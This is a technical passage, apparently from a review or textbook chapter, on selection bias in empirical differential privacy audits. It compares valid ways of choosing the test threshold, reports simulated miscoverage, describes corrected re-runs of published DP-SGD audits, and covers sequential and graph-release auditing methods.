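In the worked audit, 50 false positives and 400 false negatives certified a lower bound of 2.16 on epsilon. Suppose ten of the false positives have scores just above the threshold, but only three of the true positives do. If the auditor raises the threshold slightly, the counts become 40 and 403, and the same calculation gives 2.35.

A cluster of ten scores in a narrow range can easily arise by chance. In another 1,000 runs the cluster would be somewhere else, and an auditor who searches every threshold would find it there. The Clopper-Pearson bound accounts for chance at one threshold fixed in advance, but the search tends to pick a threshold where chance has raised the bound. Statisticians call this *selection bias*.

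If the trade-off function is Gaussian, every threshold gives the same mu when the error rates are exact, but not when they are estimated from a limited number of runs. Several audits cited the exact case to justify choosing the threshold and computing the bound from the same data.

Suppose the true mu is 1 and the auditor has 1,000 scores from each dataset. At the threshold halfway between the two means, the estimate of mu has a standard error of about 0.06. At a threshold of 2, which few scores reach, the standard error is about 0.10. The estimates from different thresholds therefore scatter around 1, and the highest is usually above 1. Converting mu to epsilon magnifies the error. At delta = 0.00001, a mu of 1 corresponds to an epsilon of 4.4, and a mu of 1.1 to an epsilon of 4.9.

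The preprint by Steinke and colleagues mentioned that lowering the stated confidence would solve the problem, but the conference version left this out.

### Valid ways to choose the threshold

Dorseuil and colleagues compare five procedures that keep the stated confidence. All of them come from standard statistics, and each has a cost.

**A fixed threshold.** The auditor picks the threshold before seeing any scores and applies the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bounds. This uses all the data and the whole permitted error, but the threshold may be a poor one, as 100.5 was for the noisy count of diabetic patients. The auditor can instead fix the number of false positives, for instance by placing the threshold so that exactly 50 of the 1,000 scores from D0 lie above it. The same bound on alpha is valid, and the auditor does not need to know the scale of the scores.

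With a holdout set, the auditor uses part of the scores to choose a threshold and computes the bound from the rest, as Jagielski and colleagues did in 2020. This leaves fewer scores for the bound, and the chosen threshold depends on how the auditor happened to split them.

For the Bonferroni correction, the auditor must fix a grid of m thresholds before seeing the scores and divide the permitted failure probability gamma by m. With gamma = 0.05 and ten thresholds, there are 20 upper bounds on error rates, two per threshold, and each may fail with probability 0.0025. By the union bound, all of them hold together with probability at least 95%, so the auditor may pick any threshold on the grid after seeing the results. A finer grid makes every bound a little looser.

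**The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality.** This result from 1956 limits how far an observed distribution can stray from the true one at any point. With n runs on each dataset, the upper bound on each error rate is the observed rate plus

√(ln(2/gamma)/(2n)),

and this holds for all thresholds at once with confidence 1 − gamma. No grid is needed. The drawback is that the margin is the same everywhere, even where an error rate is close to zero and an ordinary bound would be much tighter.

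**K-fold selection.** The auditor splits the scores into K parts, usually five. The auditor then chooses a threshold on each part and computes a bound from the other four, with a permitted error of gamma/5 per bound. The largest of the five bounds is valid by the union bound. Each bound uses 80% of the scores, compared with 50% when the auditor holds out half.

For 1,000 runs on each dataset and gamma = 0.05, the DKW margin is √(ln(40)/2000), or about 0.043. In the worked audit, the upper bound on alpha becomes 0.093 and the one on beta 0.443. The main formula then gives ln(0.557/0.093), or about 1.79, down from 2.16. The table compares the procedures, assuming each one uses a threshold with observed error rates of 5% and 40%.

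| Procedure | Certified epsilon |
|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 2.16 |
| Bonferroni, 10 thresholds | 2.04 |
| Holdout, half of the scores | 2.03 |
| K-fold, five parts (one typical part) | 2.02 |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 1.94 |
| DKW | 1.79 |

DKW does badly here because alpha is small. Its margin of 0.043 nearly doubles an observed alpha of 0.05, and even a test with no observed errors could certify an epsilon of only 3.1. For error rates near 50%, the DKW margin of 4.3 percentage points is slightly smaller than the 4.5 points from a Bonferroni correction over ten thresholds. DKW therefore suits an audit that assumes a Gaussian trade-off, which can use thresholds in the middle of the distributions. It suits the main formula much less, because the best thresholds for that formula often have a very small alpha.

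The same procedures work for audits with one training run, with the number of guesses in place of the threshold. The exception is the DKW inequality, which requires independent scores, because the scores of canaries in the same model are dependent. The auditor can fix the number of guesses in advance, apply a Bonferroni correction over a grid of candidate numbers, or choose the number using a random half of the canaries and count correct guesses on the other half. K-fold selection works the same way.

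### Simulated audits with a known answer

Dorseuil and colleagues simulated a Gaussian mechanism to measure how often each procedure fails. They drew scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 for D0 and mean mu for D1, so the true mu was known and thresholding the score was the best possible test. For each of 12 settings, they ran 10,000 audits at 95% confidence and measured the *miscoverage*, the fraction of audits whose lower bound on mu was above the true value. Miscoverage should be at most 5%.

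The table shows the miscoverage for auditors who report the best threshold without a correction.

| True mu | 100 runs on each dataset | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

The miscoverage grows with the number of runs, although the typical error shrinks because the bounds get closer to the true mu. One likely reason for the growth is that a larger sample gives the auditor more usable thresholds far into the tails, where the estimates are nearly independent of those in the middle.

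The value for a mu of 4 with 100 runs is zero because the bound cannot exceed 4. With 100 runs on each dataset, even a test without errors gives a lower bound of only about 3.6.

None of the valid procedures failed in more than 0.42% of audits. The Bonferroni correction failed too rarely to register in any setting. Even the fixed threshold, which involves no correction for selection, failed in at most 0.29%. These rates are low because bounding alpha and beta separately is conservative. At the halfway threshold, the reported mu is too high only if the two estimates together are too low by about 2.8 standard errors, which happens in about 0.28% of audits.

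This slack also partly protects auditors who select the best threshold. At 99% confidence, their bounds' miscoverage stayed below the permitted 1% in all settings with 100 or 1,000 runs, but exceeded it in all four settings with 10,000 runs, reaching as much as 3.0%. An uncorrected bound is therefore sometimes acceptable, but an auditor can't tell when without knowing the true epsilon or repeating the audit many times.

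### What happened to the published bounds

Dorseuil and colleagues then re-ran the main experiments of six earlier papers, 16 times each, changing only how they calculated the bound. Two of these papers have not been discussed yet. Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited only the final model, after starting training from worst-case initial parameters. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot also audited only the final model, but let the attacker insert gradients during training.

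In each table cell, the left number is the average bound with the papers' own uncorrected selection, and the right number is the average bound from the best valid procedure in that setting.

| Audit | Claimed epsilon 1 | Claimed 2 | Claimed 4 | Claimed 8 | Higher claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (2023) | 0.54 → 0.04 | – | 3.11 → 1.84 | 6.83 → 5.38 | 16: 14.08 → 11.95 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 0.55 → 0.36 | 1.13 → 0.85 | 2.04 → 1.67 | 3.57 → 3.09 | – |
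| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 0.70 → 0.47 | 1.44 → 1.06 | 2.69 → 2.13 | 5.18 → 4.39 | – |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 0.63 → 0.16 | 1.52 → 1.01 | 3.47 → 2.74 | – | 10: 9.14 → 8.06 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | 0.72 → 0.49 | – | 3.31 → 3.01 | 7.11 → 6.60 | 12: 10.57 → 9.86; 24: 20.02 → 18.94 |

The figures on the left differ from the published ones because they come from new experiments, some with a different network. For example, the audit by Nasr and colleagues ran here on a different kind of CIFAR-10 classifier.

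The correction matters most when the claimed epsilon is small. It lowered the bound from the audit by Nasr and colleagues by 93%, to almost zero, for a claimed epsilon of 1, and by 15% for a claimed epsilon of 16. That audit had been the main evidence that the analysis of DP-SGD is nearly tight. For claimed epsilons of 4 and above, the uncorrected bounds were 78% to 88% of the claimed value, and the corrected bounds were 46% to 75%. The analysis may still be nearly tight, but the audit is much weaker evidence of that than it seemed.

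The uncorrected version would also have raised false alarms. At a claimed epsilon of 8, its bounds averaged 6.83, with a standard deviation of 1.03. If they were roughly normally distributed, about one audit in eight would have given a bound above 8 for a correct program. The valid DKW bounds averaged 5.38, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so 8 was more than three standard deviations above their average.

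The correction lowered the one-run bounds by 13% to 34%, and the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues still gave higher bounds than that of Steinke and colleagues. Among the two audits of the final model, it lowered the bound of Annamalai and De Cristofaro much more than the other, by 21% compared with 9% at a claimed epsilon of 4. Their audit used 500 models with the canary and 500 without, while the other used 5,000 runs in total, which probably explains much of the difference.

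Jagielski and colleagues had already used a holdout set, and their bounds rose by up to 40% because K-fold selection uses the same models more efficiently. The bounds went from 0.15 to 0.20 at a claimed epsilon of 1, from 0.37 to 0.52 at 2, from 0.69 to 0.88 at 4, and from 0.94 to 1.10 at 8.

The gain at 8 is smaller because the audit was already near the highest bound it could give. The re-run always inserted four copies of the canary, which limited the bound to about 1.13 with the original method and 1.19 with K-fold selection. The DKW bound was 0.70, and its maximum was 0.73.

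### How much of the drop was error

Dorseuil and colleagues point out that the difference between the two numbers in each cell overstates how wrong the old bounds were. The valid procedures are conservative. In the simulation, they failed in fewer than 0.5% of audits when 5% was allowed, so an ideal 95% bound would lie between the two numbers. Nobody can say exactly where, because the true epsilon for comparing these attacks is unknown for a real model.

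A smaller effect acts in the opposite direction. The numbers on the right come from the valid procedure that the researchers found to be best in each setting after seeing the results. An auditor has to commit to one procedure in advance, because reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection. In the audit by Nasr and colleagues at a claimed epsilon of 8, an auditor who had committed to K-fold selection would have obtained 4.89 instead of 5.38.

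No procedure was best in every setting. DKW was best for most many-run audits that assume a Gaussian trade-off, and holdout was best for some one-run audits. K-fold selection was first or second in nearly every setting, and Dorseuil and colleagues suggest it as the default. They also recommend that auditors choose the procedure before seeing the scores and report which one they used. In their view, the older bounds are still informative estimates of leakage, but auditors should not use them as certified bounds. This matters most to regulators, who could wrongly accuse a compliant company in up to one audit in five if they relied on the older bounds.

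### Canaries, targets and settings

Besides the threshold, an auditor can search over canaries, numbers of copies, or attacks, and the best result has the same bias.

These choices can change the bound substantially. For the Fashion-MNIST network at a claimed epsilon of 8, Jagielski and colleagues got a lower bound of 1.85 by reporting the best result from several numbers of copies, while the re-run with four copies could not have exceeded 1.13. The auditor therefore has good reason to search, and can either use separate data for the search or apply a Bonferroni correction.

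In their audit of Private Evolution, Aketi and colleagues fixed the threshold on separate data and also corrected for choosing among canaries. They tested five canaries for each attack and reported the best, allowing each canary a failure probability of 1% to keep 95% confidence for that maximum. They did not correct for having eight attacks, as they state in the paper. The union bound guarantees only 60% confidence for the best of eight bounds at 95% each. Correcting for this as well would widen each margin by about a fifth, which is a small change with so many trials.

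*Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (Fatima, Limnios and colleagues, 2026) also shows the effect. It tests programs that release an altered copy of a network, such as a record of who knows whom, while hiding any single connection. One program uses randomised response on every possible connection, so its true epsilon is known. For each of 30 connections, the auditors ran this program 10,000 times with the connection and 10,000 times without it. They chose the threshold on separate data and computed the bound from the last 20% of the outputs.

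The simplest attack checked whether the connection was in the released network. In the smaller of two networks, a karate club with 34 members, the average of 30 bounds was 0.925 at a claimed epsilon of 1 and 4.585 at a claimed epsilon of 5. The highest bounds were 1.014 and 5.024, respectively. Both exceed the claimed epsilon, so they are false if the program is correct.

The individual audits were done correctly, but with 30 bounds at 95% confidence, one or two may be too high, and taking the maximum selects for them. Fatima and colleagues describe the maximum as an empirical summary and claim validity only for the individual bounds. To make the maximum valid, an auditor could divide the permitted error by 30, which would lower each bound by about 0.06 at a claimed epsilon of 1.

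### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor may also run the mechanism 500 times, find a bound just below the claimed epsilon, and run it another 500 times. If the auditor stops as soon as the bound exceeds the claim, the bound no longer holds at its stated confidence level, for the same reason as before: the auditor used the results to choose the most favourable time to stop.

*Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* measures the effect with a standard example. Many analysts each draw data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and test after every new observation whether the mean is 0, each time with a 5% chance of a false rejection. After 200 observations, about 24% of them have wrongly rejected at least once, and all of them eventually will if they never stop testing.

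Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this, but the right number depends on how large the violation is, which the auditor does not know. The audit may end up inconclusive or use more runs than it needed. Sequential tests solve this problem by letting the auditor look at the results at any time.

González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, use a method that resembles betting against the privacy claim:

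1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each new pair of outputs, one from each dataset, choose a function that is meant to take higher values on one dataset than on the other, and choose a stake. Both choices may depend on everything seen so far.
3. After seeing the pair, multiply the wealth by 1 + stake × (difference − tau). The difference is between the function's values on the two outputs, and tau is the largest average difference that the claimed epsilon allows.
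4. Reject the claim if the wealth ever reaches 1/gamma, which is 20 at 95% confidence.

If the claim is true, each factor is at most 1 on average, so the wealth does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. If the claim is false, the wealth grows exponentially once the method has learned a good function and stake.

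The function comes from a fixed family of smooth functions, and the largest average difference that any of them can show is the *maximum mean discrepancy* between the two output distributions. The paper proves that for an (epsilon, delta)-differentially private mechanism, this discrepancy is at most

tau = √2 × (1 − 2(1 − delta)/(1 + e^epsilon)).

In one experiment, four faulty programs computed a noisy average but used the exact number of records somewhere in the calculation. At a claimed epsilon of 0.01, the test caught three of them in every trial, after 192 to 331 observations on average. It caught the fourth in 85% of trials, after about 1,140 observations. It never rejected the two correct programs. An earlier test with a fixed sample size had missed two of the faulty programs even with 500,000 observations. Part of the improvement comes from a tighter formula for tau rather than from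 stopping early.

To get a lower bound on epsilon, González and colleagues test many candidate values in parallel on the same outputs and report the smallest one the test does not reject. This bound can be slightly too high even when the test works perfectly. If the true epsilon is 0.45 and the candidates are 0.4 and 0.5, the test rejects 0.4 and keeps 0.5, so the reported bound is 0.5. It is safer to report the candidate just below the smallest one not rejected, which is 0.4 here. That bound can be too high only if the test rejects a candidate at or above the true epsilon, so searching over candidates needs no Bonferroni correction.

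The method works poorly for large epsilons. The formula for tau levels off at √2 (about 1.41) and gives 1.28 at epsilon = 3, which leaves little room to show a violation. The auditors applied the test to the noisy gradients of a faulty DP-SGD program, with each training step as one observation. The test rejected a claimed epsilon of 0.01 per step after 60 observations on average. But the lower bound had reached only 0.43 after 250 observations and 0.59 after 2,500, although the program was not private.

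The sequential test in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* checks a whole trade-off curve instead. It keeps updating its estimates of a classifier's alpha and beta, and rejects the claim when the estimated point falls below the claimed curve by more than a set margin. The margin comes from the theory of Brownian motion, the random path that a running total of many small independent errors resembles. It is based on a boundary that such a path has probability gamma of ever crossing.

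On the noisy averages, this test needed about 10% to 25% of the observations that González and colleagues had reported for small epsilons. It needs at most a logarithmic factor more runs than a test whose sample size was chosen with perfect knowledge of the violation. Its false alarm rate is approximately gamma, because the theory requires a large enough initial sample. According to the paper, 50 outputs are enough in practice.

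Both papers help auditors catch a faulty program in few runs. They help less with establishing a high lower bound on the epsilon of a correct program, which takes many runs in any case.

### Audits that fix the test in advance

Several audits from 2026 separate the search for a test from the test itself. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) presents a toolkit that does this in two stages. The auditor first supplies two neighbouring graphs and a list of statistics, such as the number of edges or the largest number of connections any node has.

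It first runs the mechanism on both graphs and computes every statistic. For each statistic, it tries every observed value as a threshold, in both directions and with both formulas for epsilon, and keeps the combination that gives the highest raw epsilon. It then freezes this choice, runs the mechanism again on both graphs, and computes Clopper-Pearson bounds from the new outputs only.

The toolkit's search stage looks for the threshold with the highest raw epsilon, which often has very few false positives, where raw epsilon is least reliable. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, one false positive and 30 true positives give a raw epsilon of 3.4 but a certified one of only 1.3. The bound is still valid, but the toolkit may end up with a weak test. The holdout procedure of Dorseuil and colleagues avoids this by searching for the highest certified bound.

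D'Silva and colleagues used the toolkit on PrivDPR, a published method for releasing synthetic graphs with a claimed epsilon of 0.1 for a change to all of one person's connections. They used 200 trials to choose the test and 200 to evaluate it. A test based on the number of edges gave a certified lower bound above 0.1 at 99% confidence on all six pairs of graphs. On one of the two pairs from real social networks, a test based on the largest number of connections any one person has did not detect a violation.

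The 99% confidence applies to each combination of graphs and statistic separately, and the paper makes no claim about all of them together. The search over statistics still cannot explain the result here, because the evaluation runs for the six pairs were separate. The probability that a given statistic gives false violations for all six is therefore at most one in a trillion.

Zareian Jahromi and colleagues recommend that audits of face generators label each reported epsilon by what supports it. Some are only diagnostics, which depend on a model of the data, and others come from putting estimates into a valid formula without allowing for chance. They count only a bound with a finite-sample confidence level as a certificate. To show why the labels are needed, they used mechanisms that ignored their input. The true epsilon was 0, but two diagnostic scores called "epsilon" stayed large. For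 the certified bounds, they chose the pair of people, the classifier and the threshold on development images, then ran the test once on reserved images.

Cebere and colleagues' audit of 12 privacy libraries mostly avoids statistics. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the input and output of each noise-adding routine. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but makes each routine return its recorded output. Because the noisy outputs are the same in both runs, only the inputs to the routines should differ. Any other difference means private data has leaked into a part of the program that should not depend on it.

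The tool also compares the inputs that each routine receives in the two runs. In one example, a program doubles a count before adding noise, but scales the noise as if one person could change the doubled count by only 1. The inputs differ by 2, which immediately reveals the mistake and the line that caused it.

These checks have no threshold and no confidence level, so a single mismatch is proof, and the auditor can try any number of dataset pairs without a correction. But the tool assumes that the noise-adding routines themselves are correct. A second mode handles routines the auditor does not trust. It runs each one many times on its two recorded inputs and estimates its privacy loss from the outputs. This takes much less computation than running the whole program each time, but it is again a statistical audit, so an auditor who searches for the worst routine or the worst pair of inputs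 has to account for that search.
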